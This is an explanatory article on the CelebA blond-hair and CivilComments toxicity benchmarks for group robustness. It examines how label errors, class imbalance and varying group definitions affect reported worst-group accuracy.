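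Jo and colleagues use the original Waterbirds for their main comparison with nine other methods, and use the corrected labels only to check two methods. A practical reason is that most published scores are for the original, so a new method tested only on clean labels would have an unfair advantage.

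## The CelebA hair-colour task and its labels

The correlation in CelebA, unlike the one in Waterbirds, was already in the photographs. But the benchmark reuses labels that other people made for another purpose, and errors in those labels affect the smallest group most.

CelebA, short for CelebFaces Attributes, contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Ziwei Liu and colleagues released it in 2015 for research on recognizing facial attributes, and each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as Eyeglasses, Smiling and Oval_Face. Sagawa and colleagues chose Blond_Hair as the label to predict and Male as the spurious attribute. They call the two classes "blond" and "dark", but "dark" includes everyone without the Blond_Hair label, even grey-haired and bald people. *Attention IoU* (2025), which uses maps of a network's attention to study bias in CelebA, credits Sagawa and colleagues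 with popularizing this pairing. Delzer and Bender (2026) still use a version of it to compare five correction methods in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

The counts below come from *ExMap*, and they add up to the full 202,599 images.

| | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | 71,629 | 66,874 | 22,880 | 1,387 | 162,770 |
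| **Validation** | 8,535 | 8,276 | 2,874 | 182 | 19,867 |
| **Test** | 9,767 | 7,535 | 2,480 | 180 | 19,962 |

Blond men make up about 0.9% of each of the training, validation and test sets. Sagawa and colleagues kept the official split and could not balance the validation and test sets as they did for Waterbirds. Anyone tuning a method for its worst group therefore has 182 validation images of blond men to use.

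The makers of CelebA split the images by person, so nobody appears in more than one part, although *ExMap* suggests that the split was random. *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (Liu and Guo, 2018) gives an average of around 20 images per person. The 180 test images of blond men may therefore show far fewer than 180 different men, which would make the group's score less precise than the number of images suggests.

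### Why gender alone predicts so little

In the CelebA training set, 98% of the 68,261 images labelled male and 76% of the 94,509 images of women are labelled not blond. A classifier that knew only a person's gender would therefore do best to answer "not blond" every time, which is right for 85.1% of the images and doesn't require knowing the gender. The rule "women are blond and men are not" is right for 55.1%, because it gets all 71,629 non-blond women wrong. In Waterbirds, by contrast, knowing the background raises the accuracy of the best possible guess from 77% to 95%.

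Gender still helps a network somewhat, because training rewards accurate probabilities as well as correct answers. Knowing the gender reduces uncertainty about the hair label by 14%, from 0.61 to 0.52 bits per image (the unit Marty and colleagues use). In Waterbirds, knowing the background reduces uncertainty about the bird label by 69%.

The CelebA training set has 48 non-blond men for every blond man, and about three non-blond women for every blond woman. A classifier that combines these odds with evidence from the hair needs about 15 times as much evidence to label a man blond as to label a woman blond. In Waterbirds, the corresponding factor for identifying a waterbird on land rather than on water is about 360. Gender should therefore count against blond men, but much less strongly than a land background counts against waterbirds. Some of the difficulty is unrelated to gender, because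 blond is the less common label for women too.

Balancing the classes to compensate for the rarity of blond hair makes gender a more useful cue. If blond and non-blond images count equally in training, the rule "women are blond and men are not" is right for 94% of the blond half and 48% of the non-blond half, or 71% overall, while always giving the same answer is right for only 50%.

This imbalance also makes the term "minority group" confusing. *Just Train Twice* lists non-blond women as a second minority group because they go against the correlation between being female and being blond, but they are the largest of the four groups, with 44% of the training images. Only blond men both go against the correlation and have few examples.

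The odds calculation assumes that blond hair looks the same on men and women, and it often does not. *Attention IoU* cites earlier work that found biases in CelebA involving unlabelled features, such as hair length and how much of the hair is visible. Short hair gives a network fewer pixels to use, and a man's short blond hair may be partly in shadow or out of the frame, so a network that ignored gender could still do worse on blond men. In Waterbirds, random pasting removes most differences of this kind. In CelebA, a low score for blond men shows that something about them is hard to classify, but further evidence is needed to show that gender is the cause.

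Delzer and Bender consider gender arguably the most complex spurious cue in their study, which also includes a watermark and background brightness. They argue that a network has to weigh many simpler features to recognize gender, among them beards, hairstyle, makeup and the shape of the chin and eyebrows. They therefore expected networks to exploit gender less. That seems reasonable, though a network could get much of the cue from beards or lipstick alone.

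They also changed the correlation by discarding images. In one version of their data, 98% of the blond people are men and 98% of the others are women. This reverses the usual correlation, and gender alone predicts hair colour with 98% accuracy. In another, 98% of the blond people are women, the non-blond class is half men and half women, and the rule "women are blond" is right for 74% of the images. Each version has 800 training images, with eight in each minority group. The photographs and labels come from the standard benchmark, but gender is a planted cue in these versions because the experimenters set its correlation with hair colour. Gender can therefore be a nearly useless or a nearly perfect predictor in the data behind a "CelebA" result.

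### What audits of the labels found

Very little is known about how the images were labelled. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) point out in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* that Liu and colleagues wrote only that "a professional labeling company" had annotated the images. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes the annotators as paid adults. Neither description defines "blond" or gives the number of people who judged each image. It is also unclear whether the annotators saw the whole photograph or only the face.

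Wu and colleagues checked the labels in three ways. First, two annotators independently labelled 1,000 random images for all 40 attributes. Second, the researchers looked for photographs that occur twice in CelebA, since both copies should have the same labels. They used face-recognition software to find similar pairs of images of the same person, then removed by hand the pairs that were not duplicates, which left 5,068. Third, two people audited the released labels directly by examining at least 500 images for each value of an attribute and settling their differences by discussion. This audit covered only the 12 attributes on which the annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time. They had agreed on Blond_Hair 89.9% of the time, so the audit gives no error rate for the label that networks are trained to predict in the benchmark.

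In *MAAD-Face* (2020), Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues had three people judge 50 random images with each label and 50 without it. Liu and Guo instead measured how often the released labels change between photographs of the same person. Their score runs from 0, when all of a person's images have the same label, to 100, when the images are evenly divided. For the 1,000 people in the test set, the average was 13.53 for Blond_Hair and 1.26 for Male. The table converts these scores to the share of a person's images whose label differs from that person's majority label.

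| Check | Blond_Hair | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators disagree, Wu and colleagues | 101 of 1,000 | 23 of 1,000 |
| Released labels conflict between copies, Wu and colleagues | 112 of 5,068 | 12 of 5,068 |
| Images that go against the person's majority, Liu and Guo | 6.8% | 0.6% |
| "Yes" labels judged wrong, Wu and colleagues | – | 4.2% |
| "No" labels judged wrong, Wu and colleagues | – | 0.18% |
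| "Yes" labels judged wrong, Terhörst and colleagues | 3 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| "No" labels judged wrong, Terhörst and colleagues | 3 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Disagreement on 101 of 1,000 images is substantial because only about 15% of CelebA is labelled blond. If each annotator had marked 150 images as blond, they would have agreed on about 100 of them, and each would have marked about 50 that the other did not. They would therefore have agreed on only half of the roughly 200 images that at least one of them marked as blond.

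The released labels are more consistent than the two annotators' labels. Wu and colleagues divide the number of conflicts between copies of the same photograph by the number expected if the labels had been assigned at random in the same proportions. The result is 0.083 for Blond_Hair and 0.005 for Male. The same formula gives about 0.40 and 0.05 for their two annotators. The company may have had a rule for what counts as blond, whereas the annotators apparently used their own judgement. The annotators also saw only cropped faces, and the crop can cut off much of the hair. It is possible that the same worker labelled both copies of some photographs, in which case the duplicates make the released labels look more reliable than they are.

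However, blond hair is rare, so the disagreement rate is higher among pairs where the label appears than among all pairs. At least one copy has the Blond_Hair label in 859 of the 5,068 pairs, and in 13% of those the other copy does not. Comparing duplicates also cannot reveal an error that the company made on both copies, as could happen if it regularly labelled light brown hair as blond.

The audit by Terhörst and colleagues checks whether the labels are correct, but it is small, and they warn that their figures are only indicators. Three errors in 50 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%. If 6% of the 24,267 training images labelled blond were wrong, that would be about 1,460 images, more than the whole group of blond men. The same rate among images labelled not blond would mean that about 8,300 of them show blond people. The reported recall of 94% (the share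 of truly blond people who are labelled blond) applies to a sample with equal numbers of both labels. The training set has many more non-blond images, so the same error rates would give a recall of about 73%.

Many of these cases are probably borderline rather than careless. CelebA allows only yes or no, so somebody had to decide about every head of dark blond hair and every face under a hat. Terhörst and colleagues trained a classifier on CelebA's labels and used it to label another collection of faces, leaving an attribute undefined wherever the classifier was unsure. Their evaluators checked 100 of the resulting hair labels and agreed with all of them. Wu and colleagues likewise recommend a third value for information that is not visible.

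Error estimates for the whole dataset are harder to apply to a single label such as Blond_Hair, because each image has 40 labels. Lingenfelter and colleagues (2022), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset*, estimate that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels, and doubt that CelebA is a suitable benchmark for classification with rare classes. If errors were independent and equally common across attributes, an error rate of just 1% per label would be enough to give a third of the images a wrong label. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) gives a lower estimate. It reports a careful review of 100 random images, 15 of which had a wrong label, which would mean about 30,000 mislabelled images in the whole dataset. The paper identifies missing No_Beard labels as a common fault, but these do not affect the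 hair-colour benchmark.

None of these audits examines blond men separately, and random samples include few of them. About nine of the 1,000 images that Wu's annotators labelled would have been in that group, as would about three of the 50 blond-labelled images in the audit by Terhörst and colleagues.

Nobody seems to have tested whether annotators judged hair colour by the same standard on men and women. They may have called the same shade blond on a woman and light brown on a man. If so, the label would depend partly on gender, and a network that used gender would be correctly reproducing the annotators' judgements.

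### How errors pile up among blond men

If a small fraction of a large group is mislabelled, those images can make up much of a smaller group. Suppose the labelling company marked 1% of non-blond men as blond. About 670 of the 1,387 training images labelled as blond men would then show men with other hair colours, which is nearly half the group. The same error rate among non-blond women would account for about 720 of the 22,880 images labelled as blond women, or 3%. The table repeats the calculation for lower error rates.

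| Assumed share of non-blond people labelled blond | Wrong labels among "blond men", training | Wrong labels among "blond men", test | Wrong labels among "blond women", training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 67 (5%) | 8 (4%) | 72 (0.3%) |
| 0.3% | 201 (14%) | 23 (13%) | 215 (0.9%) |
| 1% | 669 (48%) | 75 (42%) | 716 (3%) |

If a share $r$ of a group with $N$ members is mislabelled into a smaller group with $n$ members, the wrong labels make up about $rN/n$ of the smaller group. For men $N/n$ is 48, and for women it is about 3. Errors in the other direction have almost no effect on the larger group. If the company had labelled 100 blond men as non-blond, they would make up 0.15% of the 66,874 non-blond men.

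Among duplicate images labelled not blond, 1.3% have a copy labelled blond, so a rate near 1% is plausible for the dataset as a whole. But most of these conflicts probably involve women with hair between blond and brown, because there are so many more of them. For men, the rate cannot be much above 2%, since only 2% of them are labelled blond.

Errors in the Male label also put blond women in the group. Wu and colleagues found 21 wrong labels among 500 images labelled male, but only one among 563 labelled not male. At that 4.2% error rate, almost 2,900 women in the training set would be labelled as men. If 24% of them were blond, as among other women, they would account for about 690 of the 1,387 "blond men", again half the group. Unlike the previous estimate, this one starts from a measured error rate.

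Other evidence suggests a much smaller number. The duplicate pairs contain 4,488 images labelled male. If 4.2% of those labels had been isolated slips, about 190 pairs should conflict, but only 12 do. Either most of the errors repeat from copy to copy, perhaps because the face is hard to judge, or the sample of 500 was unlucky. Long blond hair would presumably have led annotators to choose "woman", so the share of blond people among these errors is probably below 24%. Liu and Guo's figure gives another rough check. If 0.6% of the training images had the wrong gender label and all of them showed women labelled as men, about 250 would be blond at the usual rate, or 18% of the group. Some of the inconsistencies Liu and Guo found may not be labelling errors, because CelebA also files some photographs under the wrong person. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier cleaning effort that cut the dataset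 to 197,477 images for that reason.

Methods that protect rare groups make labelling errors count for more. If training gives all four groups equal weight, each image of a blond man weighs 48 times as much as one of a non-blond man. At the lowest error rate in the table, 67 dark-haired men are labelled blond. In ordinary training, they make up 0.1% of the dark-haired men, and a network can learn to ignore them. With equal group weights, they carry nearly 5% of the total weight of dark-haired men. To fit them, a network has to memorize individual faces or classify darker hair as blond.

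One experiment suggests that errors in the gender label hinder training less. Sagawa and colleagues replaced Male with Wearing_Lipstick and added four attributes unrelated to the task, which increased the number of groups to 64. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst of the original four groups fell only from 86.7% to 78.9%.

### The highest score worth aiming at

The formula used for Waterbirds gives a group's measured accuracy as $A=(1-m)a+me$, where $m$ is the share of wrong labels, $a$ the accuracy on correctly labelled images, and $e$ the share of wrong labels that the classifier reproduces. A classifier that judged hair colour perfectly would score $1-m$. If 1% of non-blond men were mislabelled as blond, $m$ would be 42% among the test images labelled as blond men. The perfect classifier would then score only 58% on that group, and any classifier that scored higher would be reproducing some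 of the wrong labels.

Published scores rule out a case that bad, at least for plain slips. Since $a$ cannot exceed 1, the formula gives

$$m\le\frac{1-A}{1-e}.$$

The best group DRO model of Sagawa and colleagues reached 88.9% accuracy on its worst group, so it classified at most 11.1% of non-blond men as blond. If the men mislabelled as blond look like other non-blond men, then $e$ is at most 0.111 and $m$ is at most 12.5%. That is about 22 of the 180 test images, or a labelling error rate of 0.3% among non-blond men. The limit is approximate because the 88.9% comes from so few images.

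It also does not cover borderline hair. A man with light brown hair and a blond label does not look like a typical non-blond man, and a network may well learn to label him blond. Such labels need not reduce the highest achievable accuracy if the company applied the same standard throughout the training and test sets. No network can learn the inconsistencies, however. If the company labelled the two copies of each duplicate independently, the conflicts between them imply a lowest possible error of between 1.1% and 2.2% of all images. Average accuracy could still be high, but the errors could be much more frequent among 180 images of men with unusual hair.

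Wrong gender labels instead raise the score on blond men. A blond woman labelled as a man is easier to classify correctly, because the correct answer is still "blond" and a classifier that relies on gender is more likely to give that answer for a woman. If a classifier recognizes 40% of blond men and 90% of blond women, and one image in ten in the "blond men" group shows a woman, its measured accuracy is 45%. Errors in the gender label therefore hide some of a network's dependence on gender, while errors in the hair label exaggerate it, since a dark-haired man correctly classified as "not blond" counts as a failure on a blond man. Determining which effect is larger requires an audit of the group.

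Wu and colleagues cleaned the labels for another CelebA attribute, Mouth_Slightly_Open, which were wrong for 21% of the images labelled "no". Four networks trained and tested on the original labels were right about 94% of the time. On cleaned test labels, the networks trained on the original labels scored between 85% and 86%, while networks trained on cleaned labels scored a little over 95%. The original 94% was partly a result of the networks learning the company's labelling habits. The Blond_Hair labels are probably more accurate than these, but if only the test labels are corrected, a drop in accuracy may come from the training labels rather than the networks.

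A worst-group accuracy of 100% is not a sensible target for the hair-colour task. The audit by Terhörst and colleagues suggests a ceiling of about 94% for blond-labelled images in general. The ceiling for blond-labelled men could be somewhat lower, though probably not below the high eighties that group DRO has already reached. Label errors of this size can't explain an improvement from 60% to 85%, but an improvement from 89% to 91% amounts to about four photographs, which would be worth looking at before crediting the method. A few people could check all 180 test images in this group by hand in an afternoon.

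## How CivilComments sorts online comments into groups

The smallest test group in the usual version of CivilComments has 520 comments, almost three times the number of test images of blond men in CelebA. But a single comment can mention several identities, or none. Researchers handle this in different ways, so the worst-group accuracies reported in two papers on CivilComments can measure different things.

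### From a closed platform to a dataset

Civil Comments was a commenting platform whose users helped moderate discussions. It closed in 2017, and its public comments became an open archive for research, according to *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification* (2019). *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) describes the comments as coming from independent English-language news sites and dating from 2015 to 2017.

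In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) turned about 1.8 million of these comments into a dataset for measuring bias in toxicity classifiers. They define a toxic comment as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. Crowd workers rated each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". According to Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023), in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, ten people typically rated each comment, but some comments had more than 100 raters.

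The toxicity score is the share of raters who chose one of the two toxic answers. Undecided answers count as "Not Toxic", as *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) explains. If four of ten raters call a comment toxic and the other six are undecided, its score is 0.4.

For about 450,000 comments, raters also answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a list of identities. Each of these comments has 24 scores, one for each identity, showing the share of raters who chose it. Raters can catch references that a keyword search would miss, such as "same-sex marriage". The scores only record which identities a comment mentions. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), which uses the dataset to test a statistical method, points out that a toxic comment labelled with an identity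 need not direct its toxicity at that identity.

The 450,000 comments with identity labels are not a random sample, because Borkan and colleagues used models to preselect some of them so that raters would often see identity content. This preselection influenced how many of them mention an identity. The share of toxic comments is 11.3% among those with identity labels, about 7% among the rest, and about 8% overall.

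### The WILDS version

Most work on spurious correlations uses Koh and colleagues' WILDS version, which keeps only the comments with identity labels. They convert every score to a yes or no by majority vote, in practice with a threshold of 0.5. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) gives the example of a comment ending "Who would read a book by a woman", which has a toxicity score of 0.83 and so counts as toxic. Another comment, which asks why somebody assumed that the nurses in a story were women, scores 0.0.

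Papers that apply the threshold themselves differ on how to label a score of exactly 0.5. *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification* counts it as toxic, whereas Duchêne and colleagues require more than 0.5. If ten raters split five to five, the two rules give opposite labels.

Koh and colleagues reduce the 24 identities to eight: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. LGBTQ combines five of the original identities, and "other religions" combines Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and a catch-all category. A combined identity counts as mentioned if at least one of its parts passes the threshold. If four of ten raters choose "homosexual" and four others choose "bisexual", neither part passes, so the comment does not count as mentioning LGBTQ people, even though eight raters saw such a mention. The eight identities leave out Asian, Latino, heterosexual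 and disabled people, among others.

The training set has 269,038 comments, the validation set 45,180 and the test set 133,782. Koh and colleagues put all comments on the same news article in the same set, so a classifier cannot gain from having seen other parts of the discussion. They also made the test set about three times as large as the original test set to better measure accuracy on small groups.

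Each identity forms two groups, one for each label, for a total of sixteen. The table gives their sizes in the test set, and the training and validation sets have similar proportions. The row for comments without an identity uses counts from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023).

| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic | Toxic | Share toxic |
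|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 3,335 | 1,537 | 31.5% |
| **White** | 5,723 | 2,246 | 28.2% |
| **LGBTQ** | 3,210 | 1,216 | 27.5% |
| **Muslim** | 5,355 | 1,627 | 23.3% |
| **Male** | 12,092 | 2,203 | 15.4% |
| **Other religions** | 2,980 | 520 | 14.9% |
| **Female** | 14,179 | 2,270 | 13.8% |
| **Christian** | 12,101 | 1,260 | 9.4% |
| **None** | 74,780 | 6,455 | 7.9% |
| **All comments** | 118,558 | 15,224 | 11.4% |

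The rows overlap because a comment can mention more than one identity. Koh and colleagues give the example "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?", which belongs to two groups: non-toxic comments that mention Black people and non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. A classifier that flags a test comment like this as toxic loses accuracy in both groups. The eight identity rows add up to 71,854 entries, but only 52,547 test comments mention any identity, an average of about 1.4 entries each.

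The other 81,235 test comments, 61% of the total, belong to none of the sixteen groups. A classifier could misclassify all of them without changing its worst-group accuracy, although its average accuracy would fall sharply.

### How much a mention reveals

In the training set, 16.4% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of those that do not. Labeling a comment toxic whenever it mentions an identity, and non-toxic otherwise, would be correct for 61.7% of the training comments, while labeling every comment non-toxic would be correct for 88.7%.

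Knowing whether a comment mentions an identity reduces the uncertainty about its label from 0.510 to 0.498 bits, or 2.4%. The corresponding reduction is 14% for gender in CelebA and 69% for the background in Waterbirds. *Change is Hard* does not mark CivilComments as having a spurious correlation, which is at least close to right for this version of the attribute.

The class imbalance matters more, with 7.8 non-toxic training comments for every toxic one. The ratio is 5.1 to 1 among comments that mention an identity and 11.6 to 1 among the others, so the odds of toxicity are about 2.3 times as high when a comment mentions an identity. The equivalent factor is about 15 for CelebA and about 360 for Waterbirds.

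Mentions of particular identities are stronger cues. The odds of toxicity are about 3.9 times as high for comments that mention Black people as for all other test comments. But only 3.6% of comments mention Black people, so knowing whether a comment does so reduces uncertainty about whether it is toxic by only 1.6%. "Non-toxic" remains the better guess for every identity in the table, because more than two-thirds of the comments in each row are non-toxic.

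### Rival definitions of a group

The sixteen overlapping groups are still in use. For example, *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) scores its classifiers on them. Other papers use different groups for training, for scoring or for both. The table shows where the bicycle comment goes under six definitions of the groups.

| Attribute combined with the label | Number of groups | Groups that contain the bicycle comment |
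|---|---|---|
| Each of eight identities | 16, overlapping | Black, non-toxic; LGBTQ, non-toxic |
| Any identity or none | 4 | Identity, non-toxic |
| Black or not | 4 | Black, non-toxic |
| First identity mentioned | Varies | Black, non-toxic |
| Each identity and each pair | 72, overlapping | The two from the first row; Black and LGBTQ, non-toxic |
| Exact combination of identities | 512 | Black and LGBTQ only, non-toxic |

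The alternative groupings exist mainly because of how models are trained. Group DRO, as usually implemented, tracks one loss per group and requires each example's group as input. The WILDS software package supplies a single group number per comment, and its group-based sampling picks groups with equal probability before picking comments from them. Neither the loss tracking nor the sampling has a natural way to handle a comment with two group numbers.

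One solution is to train on four groups and evaluate on sixteen. *Just Train Twice* does this, using whether a comment mentions any identity as the attribute for training. Koh and colleagues, and later *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, instead use whether it mentions Black people. Koh and colleagues chose that attribute because, among the non-toxic groups, an earlier model did worst on comments mentioning Black people. Training with it slightly improved accuracy on the groups that mention Black people but lowered it on some other groups, including non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people.

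The attribute "any identity or none" treats mentions of Christians and mentions of Black people alike, although comments that mention Black people are toxic more than three times as often. If training gives all four groups equal weight, each toxic comment that mentions an identity counts about 5.1 times as much as each non-toxic comment that does. Toxic comments then make up about 70% of the total weight of comments that mention Black people, and about 35% for comments that mention Christians. Balancing removes the link between toxicity and identity mentions in general, but a mention of Black people now makes "toxic" the better guess.

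The finest partition avoids this by giving each exact combination of the eight identities its own groups. Koh and colleagues trained a group DRO model on these 512 groups, and it performed similarly to their other group DRO models. Many of the groups must be tiny or empty, since only 108,121 training comments mention any identity. If training samples groups equally, a group of five comments is drawn as often as one with more than 100,000.

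Papers describe the four-group version in two ways. LaBonte and colleagues describe the attribute as a mention of any of the eight identities, as do Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. WILDS also supplies a ready-made column for any identity, which Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, defines as at least one of the 24 original scores reaching 0.5. A comment that mentions only Asian people counts as an identity comment by the second description but not by the first. *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification* adds up the scores without applying a threshold to each identity, and in its final experiments trains its baseline only on comments with a total below 0.25.

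*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) assigns each comment to the first identity it mentions. Each comment then belongs to one group, but a comment like the bicycle one no longer affects the LGBTQ score. The paper samples from all 1.8 million comments. Of its 20,000 test comments, 18,217 fall into the group with no identity and 146 fall into the Black group. Most of the 1.8 million comments never received identity labels, so many in the "no identity" group may mention an identity.

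Finer groups can also show failures that the sixteen groups miss. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) adds every pair of identities, such as toxic comments that mention both men and Christians, which makes 72 groups. Every method it compares gets a lower worst-group score on these than on the sixteen. The worst-group score is a minimum, so adding groups cannot raise it, and some of the drop probably comes from chance errors in small groups. Koh and colleagues avoided such intersections because they considered the accuracies too hard to estimate with the data available.

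### Why published scores for ordinary training differ

Published worst-group accuracies for ordinary training, with or without class balancing, differ by more than 25 percentage points. The lowest cited here, 51.2%, comes from a network that Idrissi and colleagues trained after discarding most of the non-toxic comments to balance the classes. The table shows results from training on all the comments, which range from 56% to almost 79%.

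| Source | Network | Training | Groups scored | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | DistilBERT | ERM | 16 | 56.0% |
| *Just Train Twice* | BERT | ERM | 16 | 57.4% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | BERT | ERM | Probably 16 | 61.3% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | BERT | Class-balanced | Probably 16 | 67.5% |
| LaBonte and colleagues | BERT | Class-balanced | 4 | 61.4% |
| Earlier work, quoted by LaBonte and colleagues | – | Class-balanced, stopped early | 4 | 78.9% |

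The choice of network seems to matter least. Researchers pretrain BERT, a language model, on books and Wikipedia before training it on the comments. DistilBERT is a smaller version. *Just Train Twice* used the same training settings as Koh and colleagues, but with BERT instead of DistilBERT, and scored 1.4 points higher, which is less than the 3.6-point spread between repeated runs in the original experiment. Idrissi and colleagues also used BERT, but they tried 50 combinations of settings and trained for up to seven epochs instead of five, which may explain their extra four points.

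The group definition has a larger effect. Idrissi and colleagues describe the four-group version as a way to train group DRO, so they presumably evaluated on the sixteen-group version. Their class-balanced result is 11.4 points below the early-stopped result that LaBonte and colleagues quote for four groups. LaBonte and colleagues exclude sixteen-group results from their comparison for this reason.

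A rough calculation from *Just Train Twice* shows the effect for a single network. Its accuracy is 57.4% on toxic comments that mention Christians and 74.6% on toxic comments that mention Black people. The average over all eight identities, weighted by group size, is about 66%. The network's four-group score could therefore be up to about nine points higher than its published score, with the same predictions. It could also be lower than 66%, because the four-group version includes toxic comments that mention no identity, which the sixteen groups ignore.

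Training settings can matter even more. The last two rows of the table use the same four groups and both balance the classes, but differ by 17.5 points. LaBonte and colleagues trained their baseline without early stopping, while the quoted result comes from a model that was stopped early. Early stopping may not explain the whole gap, since the two experiments may differ in other ways.

Worst-group accuracy depends slightly on whether one averages over runs before or after taking the minimum across groups. Koh and colleagues report an average accuracy of 57.4% for toxic comments that mention other religions, but an average worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. The second figure is lower because it averages the minimum from each run, and different groups can be worst in different runs.

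### Harmless comments that a classifier calls toxic

The benchmark was motivated by classifiers that flag harmless comments for mentioning certain groups. The table shows this failure for particular identities. It gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the ERM network from *Just Train Twice* and of a DistilBERT model that Koh and colleagues trained to balance its losses on the two classes.

| Identity mentioned | ERM, non-toxic | ERM, toxic | Class-balanced, non-toxic | Class-balanced, toxic |
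|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 74.6 | 74.6 | 72.2 | 79.6 |
| **White** | 84.7 | 68.6 | 73.4 | 78.8 |
| **LGBTQ** | 82.2 | 72.1 | 76.0 | 73.7 |
| **Muslim** | 89.4 | 62.1 | 80.7 | 72.1 |
| **Male** | 93.0 | 66.6 | 88.4 | 75.1 |
| **Other religions** | 93.4 | 62.9 | 87.4 | 72.0 |
| **Female** | 94.7 | 64.7 | 90.0 | 73.7 |
| **Christian** | 96.3 | 57.4 | 92.6 | 69.2 |

The ERM network flags about one in four harmless comments that mention Black people, but only about one in 27 that mention Christians. The table lists the groups from the highest share of toxic comments to the lowest, and accuracy on non-toxic comments rises almost steadily down the table. A classifier that used the training proportions optimally would show the same pattern. To call a comment toxic, it would need the rest of the text to favour toxicity by 11.6 to 1 if the comment mentions no identity, by 9.6 to 1 if it mentions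 Christians, and by only 2.2 to 1 if it mentions Black people. It would therefore flag a sarcastic remark that favours toxicity by 5 to 1 in only the last of these cases.

Balancing the classes makes these false alarms more common, because each toxic comment then counts 7.8 times as much as a non-toxic one. With this weighting, toxic comments make up 78% of the total weight of comments that mention Black people and 70% for those that mention Muslims. Koh and colleagues' class-balanced model wrongly flags 28% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people and 19% of those that mention Muslims. Duchêne and colleagues, who also rebalanced their training data, found that several kinds of networks did worse on comments mentioning Black, gay, Muslim and white people than on those mentioning other identities. Mansouri's classifier, which uses only word frequencies, correctly classified 44.0%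 of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people and 60.1% of those that mention Muslims.

The identity word itself may not be the cause of these errors. Harmless comments about Black people may more often discuss racism or violence, or quote an insult, and raters may disagree about them more. Borkan and colleagues tested the words separately by putting 50 identity terms into simple sentences that were clearly toxic or clearly harmless. They used two versions of Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier. The older version scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" lower than a toxic sentence about another identity only 43% of the time, so the word alone was enough to cause errors. For "black" the figure was 99%, even though the word raised the scores of harmless sentences. On real comments, however, the bias towards toxicity was among the strongest for comments that mentioned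 Black people. The test sentences were easy by design, but the difference suggests that the surrounding text also contributes to the false alarms.

Worst-group accuracy can completely miss a network's use of identity mentions as a sign of toxicity. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) gives the common interpretation, that this use of identity mentions causes low worst-group accuracy under ERM. But the ERM network's worst group in *Just Train Twice* is toxic comments that mention Christians, and in Koh and colleagues' experiment it is usually toxic comments that mention other religions. A network that took any mention of religion as a sign of toxicity would be more likely to flag these comments. Their low accuracy fits better with the general rarity of toxic comments, which makes a network less likely to label any comment toxic. Koh and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy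 from 56.0% to 69.2% by balancing the two labels, without using identity information.

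## How far the toxicity and identity labels can be trusted

Toxicity labels can't be checked against a fixed answer the way a Waterbirds label can be checked against the bird's species, because toxicity depends on how people react to a comment, and reactions differ. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) lists one comment that 59% of raters called toxic: "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain". CivilComments labels a comment with that rating toxic, but would label it non-toxic if only 49% of raters had called it toxic.

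Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their way of measuring bias assumes reliable labels, and that this assumption does not always hold. They defend their approach partly by pointing out that many people rated each comment.

### A vote cut at one half

A comment that 9 of 20 raters call toxic is labeled non-toxic, while one that 11 of 20 call toxic gets the same label as one that all 20 call toxic. Yadav instead uses the share of raters who call a comment toxic as its label, and argues that a share near one half reflects a disagreement over values, not a 50% chance that a moderator's decision is objectively wrong. Adding raters would measure this disagreement more precisely but would not resolve it.

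Chance also affects the label, because only a few people rate each comment. Suppose that a share $p$ of all possible raters would call a comment toxic, and that $n$ of them rate it. If ties count as toxic, the probability of a toxic label is

$$P(\text{toxic label})=\sum_{k\ge n/2}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The table gives the chance that a fresh set of raters would produce a label that contradicts the majority of all possible raters.

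| True share who find it toxic | Wrong label, 4 raters | Wrong label, 10 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 18% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 1% |

With ten raters, a comment with a true share of 0.4 gets the wrong label 37% of the time, compared with 17% for a comment with a true share of 0.6. The rates differ because a five-five tie counts as toxic. If ties counted as non-toxic, the two rates would swap.

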